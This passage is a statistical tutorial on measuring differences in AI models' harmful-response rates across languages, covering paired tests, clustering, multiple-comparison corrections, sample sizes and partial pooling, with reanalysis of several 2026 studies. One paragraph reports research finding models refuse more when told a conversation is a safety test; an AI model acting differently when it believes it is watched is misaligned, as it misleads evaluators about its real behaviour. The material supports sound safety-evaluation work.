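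Cochran's Q is the paired counterpart of the omnibus test. Let *L* be the number of languages, *Cⱼ* the number of harmful answers in language *j*, *Rᵢ* the number of harmful answers to prompt *i*, and *T* the total. Then

Q = (*L* − 1)(*L* Σ*Cⱼ*² − *T*²) / (*LT* − Σ*Rᵢ*²).

The evaluator compares Q with a chi-squared distribution with *L* − 1 degrees of freedom. A prompt with harmful answers in every language, or in none, adds nothing to the denominator and does not affect Q, like a matching pair in McNemar's test. With two languages, Q equals (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), the chi-squared version of McNemar's test.

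In Gaikwad's data, Σ*Cⱼ*² is 251 and *T* is 35, so the numerator is 1,405. The denominator depends on how often the same request got harmful answers in more than one language. If no request did, Q is 8.0 and p = 0.15. With as much overlap as the table allows, Q is 22.3 and p = 0.0005 (own calculation). We therefore can't tell from the published table whether this omnibus test would find a difference, although the table is enough to settle the narrower comparison of English with the rest.

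Cochran's Q also checks for differences among the five other languages better than the earlier heterogeneity test, because it accounts for the shared prompts. Without English, Q ranges from 0.9 to 4.3 with four degrees of freedom, and p from 0.93 to 0.37 (own calculation). The test would not detect a difference among the five even with the greatest possible overlap.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used these tests in a much larger study of whether models behave more cautiously when told they are being tested. They sent 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to four models in English and five Indian languages. They sent each prompt with each of five introductory notes, which ranged from a plain instruction to an open statement that the conversation was a safety test. The 47,880 answers therefore come from only 399 prompts.

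Garg and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare two notes within one model and language, and Cochran's Q to compare all five. Telling a model openly about the test raised its refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average, and the rise was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of model and language. To compare languages, they used a regression with standard errors clustered by prompt.

All these tests need a usable answer to the same prompt in every language they compare. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models could decline a request before fetching a web page, and how often they did so depended on the language. To compare the harmfulness of answers in English with those in the page's language, the study kept only requests for which the model fetched the page under both conditions. The harmful share rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Using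 the same requests makes the comparison fair, but the result doesn't cover requests the model declined under either condition. An evaluator who discards a bad Yoruba translation should likewise drop that request in every language and report how many requests were dropped.

### Tested prompts and new prompts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the benchmark could have included. The same distinction applies to a harmful-response rate.

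A model's rate on the tested prompts and its rate on the wider population of prompts need different intervals. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, one run gives its exact rate on the tested prompts, apart from labelling errors. Its rate on the wider population stays uncertain because the tested prompts are only a sample. According to NIST's summary of the report, the usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the tested questions) but valid for generalized accuracy (on the wider population). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the tested questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

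The within-prompt permutation test shows that language made a difference for at least some of Gaikwad's 75 requests. The size of the average gap on new requests depends on how many different requests failed. Bengali had four harmful answers in the standard subset, and Swahili and Yoruba had six each in the contextual subset, so at least ten different requests failed. The maximum is 35. Gaikwad's paper links to a repository of code and data. If it includes a file with one row per request and one column per language, that file would give the exact number.

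The usual way to allow for related answers is a clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of answers that belong together, here the five non-English answers to one request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. When every prompt has the same number of answers, it amounts to averaging the answers to each prompt and working with the averages. If *mᵢ* is the average for prompt *i*, *m̄* is the overall average and *J* is the number of prompts, the clustered standard error is

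√[Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)²] / *J*.

If the answers to each prompt always agree, this equals the standard error for *J* independent answers. If the answers to a prompt are unrelated, it is close to the ordinary standard error for all the answers.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for an Anthropic model on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62. The 2,500 answers therefore estimated the model's average score about as precisely as 700 independent answers would (own calculation).

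The ordinary standard error for Gaikwad's pooled rate of 9.3% is 1.5 percentage points. The next table shows the two extremes that the published counts allow (my calculation). To calculate the intervals, I replaced the 375 answers with the number of independent answers that would give the same standard error, then applied Newcombe's method.

| | 35 requests failed | 10 requests failed |
|---|---|---|
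| One-sided permutation p, English against the rest | 0.0017 | 0.00002 |
| Clustered standard error of the pooled rate | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gap on new requests | 4.1 to 11.8 points | 2.7 to 17.1 points |

More overlap strengthens the evidence that language mattered for the tested requests, because luck becomes a less plausible explanation for the absence of failures in English. But it also makes the size of the gap on new requests less certain, because the estimate is based on fewer failures. The interval stays above zero in both columns, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

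A study with many more prompts suggests that the answer is somewhere in between. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, put 363 adversarial prompts to four models in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, and collected 52,272 ratings from 18 annotators. They estimated that the log-odds of getting an answer rated at least mildly harmful had a standard deviation of 1.74 between prompts. If a typical prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above it succeeds about 39% of the time, and one below it about 2% (own calculation).

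For harm ratings, the standard deviation between prompts was 1.80, while the standard deviation between the four models' averages was about 1.1 on the same scale (own calculation from the published odds ratios). Ford and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompts affects the outcome more than the choice of model, so a headline rate depends heavily on which prompts the benchmark includes.

If Gaikwad's requests varied as much as these prompts, and each was equally risky in all five languages, the 35 harmful answers would typically fall on about 21 requests. The clustered standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 14 points (own calculation). These figures are only a rough guide because the two studies used very different prompts.

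The same variation is a good reason to share prompts when comparing languages. If two languages both have a rate of 9.3%, using one list for both would give as precise a comparison as using two separate lists with about 30% more prompts (own calculation). Separate lists would cover more of the population of requests, which is better for estimating an average over all the languages.

"New requests" here means other standard and contextual behaviours from HarmBench, not requests that Yoruba speakers might write themselves.

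### When there are too few clusters

Clustered standard errors have the same weakness as the textbook interval for a proportion, because both rely on the central limit theorem. The theorem's approximation is accurate only with many clusters, and adding languages does not add clusters when each prompt is a cluster. Suppose there are 25 prompts, the true rate is 8%, and the answers to each prompt always agree across five languages. The evaluator has 125 answers, but the clustered interval is identical to the textbook interval for 25 answers, which contains the true rate only 87% of the time. If every answer is safe, the clustered standard error is zero.

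Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data with questions in related groups. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian interval from a model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Mixed models, which NIST's report recommends, also estimate the differences between prompts directly, but require more assumptions.

Even 75 prompts may not be enough to avoid the problem. If only ten of them got a harmful answer, those ten account for nearly all the variation in the formula, and a different sample with seven or fourteen such prompts would have given a noticeably different standard error. The intervals in the table above are therefore approximate, especially in the right-hand column.

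### Repeated answers to one prompt

Running each prompt several times is a cheap way to get more answers, but it does not produce more prompts. *q* is again a prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, the variance of the overall rate is

[Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]/*K*] / *n*.

Repeating each prompt reduces only the second term, the prediction noise. In Miller's example, where *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

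How much repeating the prompts helps depends on the model. The two models from the first section both fail 10% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of prompts, so with 75 prompts its standard error is 3.5 points after one run and still 3.5 after ten. An evaluator who treats the 750 answers as independent would report 1.1 points. That is correct only for the other model, which fails on any prompt one time in ten (own calculation). The evaluator can tell which case applies by checking whether the same prompts keep producing harmful answers.

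Researchers in neighbouring fields also warn against treating related answers as independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on language models in psychology, gives the example of analysing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, which reduces 670 judged answers in one of its test sets to 52 independent units.

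The remedy is to keep all the data from each prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions in its bootstrap instead of individual paraphrases. In a multilingual evaluation, the bootstrap should resample each request with all its translations and their answers. In a permutation test, all ten answers in a language should move together when the labels are shuffled.

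An evaluator can also remove prediction noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting, because it can change the rate as well as the noise. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and on every prompt it has a 10% chance of starting to comply. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier word, so it refuses everything and its harmful-response rate falls from 10% to 0%. Dahir used settings of this kind, as did Garg and colleagues, so their refusal rates may differ from those in products that run the same models with some randomness.

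## When can one language be singled out?

A reader might draw three claims about Swahili from Gaikwad's table: the model is less safe in Swahili than in English, it is less safe in Swahili than in Tagalog, and Swahili is tied with Bengali as the worst language. Each claim needs its own test. The counts give some support to the claim about English and none to the other two.

### Several languages against English

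An evaluator who tests five languages against English has five chances of a false positive. If the true rates were all equal, the tests were independent, and each had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, at least one test would give a false positive in 23% of evaluations, or 40% with ten tests. Fisher's test is conservative, so the actual figures for small counts are lower, but they still grow with every added test.

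The Holm correction, which Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. For *m* tests, it works in three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the ones before it are significant.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare with 0.05 directly. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to the same value. For the five languages, with 75 prompts each and two-sided Fisher tests against English, this gives (own calculation):

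| Language | Harmful answers | Fisher p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 0.0064 | 5 | 0.032 |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.0064 | 4 | 0.032 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.0135 | 3 | 0.040 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 0.0135 | 2 | 0.040 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.0583 | 1 | 0.058 |

Four languages survive and Tagalog does not. The older Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by five, so Hindi and Yoruba would fail at 0.067.

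Holm's smaller multipliers still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose *k* of the null hypotheses are true. Just before the first false positive, all *k* are still on the list, so the limit at that step is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5%. This argument does not require independent tests, which matters here because all five comparisons use the same English answers.

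Testing the ten cells separately gives a different result. The smallest p-value is 0.022, for the contextual requests in Swahili and in Yoruba (6 of 25 against 0 of 25). Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten tests gives 0.22, so no cell is statistically significant. With 25 prompts per cell, the most extreme cell would have needed eight harmful answers (32%) to remain significant after the correction (own calculation).

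### Four languages or one pooled group?

The four adjusted p-values were calculated after the counts were public, when an analyst could choose a method that keeps the languages statistically significant. They therefore don't necessarily contradict Gaikwad's view that the pooled test supports the strongest defensible claim, even though a finding about four named languages is more specific than one about an average of five.

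Whether one language can be singled out depends heavily on the family, the set of tests that share one correction. Six languages form 15 pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair must multiply the smallest p-value by 15, which gives 0.096. Testing the ten cells and the five totals also makes 15 tests and gives the same result. Adding the pooled comparison to those 15 raises its two-sided p-value from 0.0018 to 0.029, and it is the only one of the 16 that remains significant (own calculation).

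Researchers differ in how they correct for multiple tests. Garg and colleagues corrected each group of 24 related tests separately. Dahir reported intervals for each model's overall refusal rates and gaps, but labelled the results for separate harm categories exploratory and did not correct them. Either approach is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it beforehand and describes it.

The choice of test also matters. With the exact McNemar test, the same four languages remain significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.039 and 0.047. With its mid-p version, all five are significant, and Tagalog's adjusted p-value is 0.031 (own calculation). All of these comparisons depend on the English count being zero. If a single English answer had been harmful, or if the judge had labelled one harmful, no language would be significant under Fisher's test with the Holm correction.

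Gaikwad was therefore right to lead with the pooled comparison. The results for the four languages are worth reporting as exploratory, and a later study could confirm them with new prompts and a plan written in advance.

### One language against another

Swahili differs significantly from English and Tagalog does not, but this does not show that the model is less safe in Swahili than in Tagalog. A direct test of 8 harmful answers out of 75 in Swahili against 5 out of 75 in Tagalog gives p = 0.56 (own calculation). In a 2006 article, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned against inferring that two results differ because only one of them is significant. Two results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold when they differ very little, here by three answers, so an evaluator who wants to claim a difference has to test that difference.

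Readers often check whether two intervals overlap instead of testing the difference. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference will normally be significant, but it can also be significant when they do overlap. Suppose both rates have the same standard error *s*. The standard error of their difference is √2 × *s*, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.8*s*. The two intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96 × *s*, or 3.9*s*, which corresponds to p = 0.006. In Gaikwad's data, the Wilson intervals for English and Hindi overlap slightly, yet Fisher's test finds a significant difference.

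Overlap between intervals is even less informative when the languages share their prompts. In the earlier example with 10 harmful answers in English and 18 in Hindi, the intervals are 7% to 23% for English and 16% to 35% for Hindi. If all ten requests that failed in English also failed in Hindi, McNemar's test gives p = 0.008 despite the overlap.

An evaluator who searches for intervals that do not overlap can also be misled by them. *How I Aligned Your Model* covers 60 languages, which form 1,770 pairs. If all 60 had the same true rate and separate prompts, about ten pairs of intervals would not overlap by chance (own calculation).

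### A study with planned comparisons

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* used 190 harmful requests and a list of tests fixed in advance, but its results still depended on details of the analysis. The researchers split each request into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as exploiting a software vulnerability. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish, left the rest in English, and tested whether a model refuses more often when the instruction is translated than when the harmful content is.

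For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference in refusal rates was 5.3 percentage points in both Spanish and Chinese. For DeepSeek, it was 5.3 points in Spanish and −0.5 in Chinese. The three positive differences had uncorrected p-values of 0.013, 0.021 and 0.013, but none of the four differences was significant after Holm correction. The correction covered six planned tests: these four and, for each model, a test of whether the Spanish and Chinese effects differed. One of the p-values of 0.013 was the second smallest of the six, so the correction multiplied it by five, giving 0.065. The products for the other two positive differences were lower, but both were raised to 0.065 because Holm-adjusted p-values cannot decrease from one test to the next in the ranking.

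The researchers used the exact McNemar test. The mid-p version would have given adjusted p-values of 0.037 and 0.038, and all three differences would have remained significant (own calculation). Significance also depended on how many tests the correction covered. When it covered all 46 tests in the run, the smallest adjusted p-value for the four was 0.41. The researchers also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the 46 tests. This method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of even one. With it, the two Spanish differences were significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.037.

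The study handled comparisons between languages and models well because it tested them directly. For DeepSeek, the Spanish effect exceeded the Chinese one by 5.8 points (interval 2.1 to 9.5, adjusted p = 0.002). For Gemini, the two effects were equal (interval −4.9 to 5.4). A direct test of whether this gap differed between the models gave a difference of 5.9 points (interval −0.5 to 12.4, p = 0.07). The researchers concluded that they had not shown the models to differ, even though the gap was significant only for DeepSeek.

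After seeing these results, the researchers added two more models. One of them, Mistral Small 4, refused 13.7 percentage points more often in Spanish when the instruction was translated. The two versions of the instruction led to different outcomes on 30 requests, and in 28 of those the model refused only with the translated version. The difference remained significant after correction for 12 tests, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.00001. The researchers call the result exploratory because they chose the model late, but no plausible amount of searching would produce such a small p-value by chance.

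An earlier pilot shows how a gap can depend on the way an evaluator combines repeated answers. The researchers had two answers from Gemini to each version of a request and counted the version as harmful if either answer was. In 53 requests, the version with translated harmful content also had a translated qualifying phrase, and so contained more translated text. In the other 38, both versions had one translated part. The table shows how much more often Gemini complied when the harmful content was translated:

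| Answers counted | 53 requests with an extra translated phrase | 38 requests without |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the two | 13.2 points | 0.0 points |
| First only | 5.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Second only | 11.3 points | 0.0 points |

The top row suggests that the extra phrase caused the whole effect, but the first answers alone point slightly the other way. Counting a failure in either answer also raises the rates, because a request that fails 10% of the time on each attempt fails at least once in two attempts 19% of the time. The reported p-value for the 13.2 points was 0.039, but the difference between 13.2 and 0.0 has a p-value of about 0.12 (own calculation). Evaluators should decide how to combine repeated answers before seeing them, and should average them unless even one failure matters.

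### The worst language in the table

If five languages all had a true rate of 9.3% and each were tested on 75 separate prompts, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 8 percentage points (own calculation). In Gaikwad's data they differ by only 4 points, so the order of the five languages is not usable evidence of which one is least safe.

When one language has a clearer lead, an evaluator can test it against the runner-up alone. Hung and Fithian (2016) prove in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that an ordinary two-sided test between the top two groups is enough to show that the leader truly ranks first. Their main example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 caucus, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters and Ted Cruz had 214. The test gives p = 0.006, which is strong evidence that Trump was really ahead. Each following candidate can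 be compared with the next in the same way until a test fails. In this poll, that happened at fifth place, where Rand Paul and Jeb Bush were tied.

Surprisingly, the two-sided test between the leader and the runner-up needs no correction for the number of candidates. This is partly because a group can only be wrongly declared the winner if it beats the true leader by a wide margin. The runner-up scored at least as well as the true leader, so beating the runner-up by that margin is at least as hard. The test is two-sided to account for the analyst using the same data to identify the leader.

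Fisher's test is appropriate for comparing rates in separate groups of equal size. Gaikwad's data cannot identify a worst language because Swahili and Bengali are tied at eight harmful answers. If the runner-up had eight, the worst language would need at least 19 harmful answers out of 75, or 25%, to be singled out (own calculation). If the number of prompts differs between languages, comparing the top two may not be enough. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) shows that a language further down the list can be harder to rule out than the runner-up if its rate is less precise, so the evaluator has to compare the language with the highest rate with every other language.

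The same rule can test whether English is the safest of the six languages. Comparing English with Tagalog, the runner-up, gives a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hung and Fithian also give a slightly more powerful version of the rule, which raises the threshold to 0.06 for six groups, so English would pass. An evaluator who had predicted before the evaluation that English would be safest could use the one-sided p-value of 0.029. These calculations treat the prompts as separate samples, which they were not. The claim that English is safest is too weak for a headline because it passes or fails depending on such choices.

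### Why the highest rate is usually too high

Hung and Fithian mention the winner's curse, the tendency of the leading group's result to overestimate its true value. If five languages each had a true rate of 9.3% and were tested with 75 prompts each, the highest observed rate would average about 13% (own calculation). If the evaluator retested the language with that rate on another 75 prompts, its rate would probably fall, and somebody might mistake the fall for an improvement in the model.

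Selecting significant results has a similar effect. Suppose the model never gives harmful answers in English but gives them to 5% of requests in another language. With 75 prompts in each language, Fisher's test is significant only if the other language has at least six harmful answers, an observed rate of 8%. Every significant result therefore overstates the true rate, and the average among them is 9.0%, 1.8 times the true rate (own calculation). Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in 2014 and called it a type M error, for magnitude.

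The smaller the sample, the more a significant result tends to exaggerate the rate of harmful answers. With 25 prompts per language, a significant difference requires at least six harmful answers, or 24%. If the true rate is 10%, the few evaluations that find a significant difference will report at least 2.4 times the true rate. A small evaluation that singles out one language is therefore likely to exaggerate how unsafe that language is, even if it is less safe than English.

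### How many prompts a comparison needs

When English has no harmful answers and both languages have the same number of prompts, the other language needs at least six harmful answers for a two-sided Fisher p-value below 0.05 if there are 25 or more prompts per language. With 24 or fewer, five are enough. As the number of prompts grows, the p-value for six against zero rises toward 2/2⁶, or 0.031, but never exceeds it, while the p-value for five against zero rises toward 0.0625. Because the requirement stays at six as prompts are added, the harmful-answer rate needed falls from 24% with 25 prompts per language to 12% with 50, 8% with 75 and 3% with 200.

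As a rough rule for planning, if the true rate is zero in English and *p* in the other language, about 8/*p* prompts per language give an 80% chance of at least six harmful answers in the other language. That is about 80 prompts for a rate of 10%, 160 for 5% and 400 for 2%. In a family of five languages, the language with the most extreme result needs eight harmful answers to pass Holm's first step, which takes about 10/*p* prompts (own calculation).

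Most comparisons involve two rates above zero and need more. The usual formula for the number of prompts per language is

*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. Under Holm, the smallest of five p-values has to pass at the 1% level, which raises *z*₁ to 2.58. The formula relies on the normal approximation and assumes separate prompts in each language. Rounded to the nearest five, it gives (own calculation):

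| True rates | Prompts per language, one planned test | Prompts per language, first Holm step of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | 140 | 205 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 295 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 645 |
| 10.7% and 6.7% | 775 | 1,155 |
| 12% and 10% | 3,840 | 5,715 |

The fourth row uses the highest and lowest rates that Gaikwad observed outside English. Confirming a gap of that size would take more than ten times as many prompts as Gaikwad had, and more than twice the 300 standard and contextual behaviours in HarmBench. Fisher's test needs slightly more prompts than the formula gives, about 160 to distinguish 10% from 2% and 475 to distinguish 10% from 5%.

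Using the same prompts in both languages can greatly reduce these numbers. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, McNemar's test needs about 155 prompts if every request that fails in the safer language also fails in the other, and about 470 if no request fails in both (own calculation). An evaluator can estimate this overlap from a pilot, but the estimate will be uncertain because a pilot has few failures.

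Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts. An evaluator with 100 prompts per language can therefore look for large gaps, such as the 40 to 93 points that Dahir found between English and Somali, but cannot rank languages with similar rates.

### What larger evaluations found in 2026

Larger studies find gaps between languages, but the size and even the direction of these gaps vary from model to model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review published in August, still reports that studies consistently find models much more vulnerable in languages with little training data. Its evidence includes the 2023 result of a 79% success rate against GPT-4. Several evaluations of newer models do not show this pattern.

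Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to models from five developers. They tested 61 configurations, each a combination of a model and its sampling settings, and collected ten answers per prompt in each language, about 1.9 million in total. They analysed the answers with an item-response model. In 22 configurations, the model was least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations.

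The 22 are not independent findings, because Zhang and colleagues tested 16 underlying models, mostly at four settings each. The four DeepSeek configurations, for example, probably represent a single model. The evidence that English ranks last for safety is also much stronger for some models than for others. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Few of its safe answers came from misunderstanding the question; Zhang and colleagues put the share at 2.2%. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%. With 315 prompts, the standard error of such a rate could be as high as 1 point (own calculation), so English might easily have come last by chance.

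When Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with another list of prompts, *XSafety*, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as before. But the group had gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok configurations. Which language comes out worst for a given model therefore depends partly on the prompts, even when a test uses thousands of them.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, also reran MultiJail, with 13 models, most of them from 2025. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together had a harmful-response rate of 24.5%, compared with 22.2% for English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. This average gap of 2.3 points hides large differences between the models:

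| Model | Gap in points (positive: less safe in the three low-resource languages) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2, Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap has largely closed for frontier models, and the point estimates for most of them support this. Their statistics are harder to accept. They report p = 0.24 from a chi-squared test of the average gap, but a test that treated all 81,900 answers as independent would give a p-value far below 0.001 (own calculation). They mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as significant but not Llama 3.1-8B's gap of 17.4 points, although both models received the same prompts. They also write that the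 gaps for all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within 1 point of zero, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is outside that range.

If each model counts as one observation, the average gap is 2.6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 6 (own calculation). Because this is an average over a mixed group of models, an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model has a gap has to test that model.

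The wording of the requests can also reverse the direction of the difference between languages. In the main part of *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean on prompts that used tricks such as role-play to get past a model's safeguards. On the 565 tasks with no reference to a particular country, 12 of 14 models produced less harmful content in Korean. When the researchers removed the tricks and asked directly, the five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tricks worked better in English because their writers had refined them against models in English.

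*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar reversal for a single model. Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers to 6.5% of HarmBench requests in English and 4.2% of the translated ones. On 500 requests from *WildGuardMix*, the rates were 0.8% in English and 3.2% in translation. The HarmBench difference may be due to chance, because the 95% Wilson interval for 6.5% of 200 requests runs from 3.8% to 10.8% (own calculation), which includes the translated rate. A reader who saw only the HarmBench results could still conclude that Gemma is safer outside English.

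The gaps are smaller in *AIR-BENCH Live*, where the average safety score of 12 models was 0.03 lower over four languages than in English alone. The four-language average includes English, so the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger, about 0.04. The largest gap calculated this way is 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three models averaged slightly higher over the four languages than in English.

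Results for one language can also differ widely between models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o Mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while the rate in Yoruba was 35 points lower than in English for Aya 101 and 7 points lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yoruba is therefore not an unsafe language in general, and any finding about it needs to be reported with the model tested.

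For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the evidence is more consistent. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports substantially higher rates of unsafe answers outside English for this model on MultiJail, and Dahir found the same in Somali. Llama 3.1-8B also has the largest gap of the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested. These findings make Gaikwad's significant results in four languages more believable than the adjusted p-values alone would. However, because Gaikwad tested a model with an unusually large gap, the size of the difference is a poor guide to newer models.

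## Can a statistical model improve the per-language estimates?

The harmful-response rate in Tagalog can be estimated from the 75 Tagalog answers alone, which give 6.7% with a wide interval, or from all 375 answers outside English, which give 9.3% with a narrower interval. The second estimate is valid for Tagalog only if the five languages have the same true rate. Partial pooling is a compromise that combines a language's own data with the data from all the languages.

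Partial pooling can make estimates more accurate. Suppose the true rates in five languages average 9.3% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each language gets 75 separate prompts. A rate based only on one language's prompts is typically off by 3.4 points, and the pooled rate by 3.1. Partial pooling is typically off by 2.5 points if the evaluator knows the standard deviation of the true rates (own calculation). In practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and five languages are too few to do that well.

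### A logistic model for the answers

Let *qᵢⱼ* be the probability that prompt *i* gets a harmful answer in language *j*. A simple model with an English baseline is

logit(*qᵢⱼ*) = *a* + *bxⱼ* + *uⱼ* + *vᵢ*.

The logit of *q* is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. A rate of 10% has a logit of −2.2, and adding 1 raises the rate to 23%. The terms are:

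- *a*, the baseline, is the log-odds of a harmful answer to a typical prompt in English.
- *b* is the shared non-English effect. The indicator *xⱼ* is 0 for English and 1 for every other language. Because some models are least safe in English, *b* can be negative.
- *uⱼ* is the language effect, or how far language *j* lies from the average of the non-English languages. English has none.
- *vᵢ* is the prompt effect, which is high for requests that tend to get harmful answers in every language. It accounts for the languages sharing their prompts.

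This is called a mixed model because it has both fixed and random effects. It estimates the fixed effects, *a* and *b*, without restriction, but treats the random effects, *uⱼ* and *vᵢ*, as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. The spread of the language effects controls how much the model pools the per-language rates. If the spread is zero, all the non-English languages share one rate, and if it is very large, each keeps its own.

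Fitting the prompt effects requires one row of data per request, which Gaikwad's published table does not provide. Because the English count is zero, the fit also keeps improving as *a* falls and *b* rises, so neither has a finite best estimate, just as the odds ratio had none. A Bayesian prior solves this, but priors designed for accuracy scores can be a bad match for harmful-response rates. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the overall mean a normal prior on the logit scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. Applied directly to the English rate, this prior would make about 4% the most plausible value even though all 75 answers were safe (own calculation).

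### How far the estimates move

The amount of pooling is easiest to see with rates instead of logits. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give a formula for normally distributed data that amounts to

estimate for language *j* = *wp̂ⱼ* + (1 − *w*)*p̄*, with *w* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *s*²).

Here *p̂ⱼ* is the language's observed rate, *p̄* is the average over the pooled languages, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true rates, and *s* is the standard error of one observed rate. Moving the estimates toward the average is called shrinkage. It is strong when the languages have similar true rates or the samples are small.

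The simplest estimate of *σ*² is the variance of the observed rates minus the variance expected from sampling. In Gaikwad's data, the five rates have a variance of 2.7 squared percentage points, while sampling alone should produce 11.3. The difference is negative, so the estimate is set to zero, the smallest value a variance can take. The weight *w* is then also zero, and all five estimates move to 9.3%.

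When languages share prompts, sampling should produce less variance between them. But even with as much overlap as the table allows, the estimated *σ* is only 0.4 points, and the five estimates lie between 9.2% and 9.4% (own calculation).

If the true rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, about three in ten evaluations of this size would still give an estimate of zero. The next table shows how the estimates depend on *σ* (own calculation).

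| Standard deviation of true rates | Weight on the language's own rate | Tagalog | Hindi, Yoruba | Swahili, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one pooled rate) | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 1 point | 8% | 9.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 3 points | 44% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 points | 69% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| No pooling | 100% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

### A prior on the spread

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior over possible values of *σ*, updates it with the data, and averages the per-language estimates over the updated distribution instead of relying on a single value. It therefore allows for some variation between languages even when the simple estimate of *σ* is zero.

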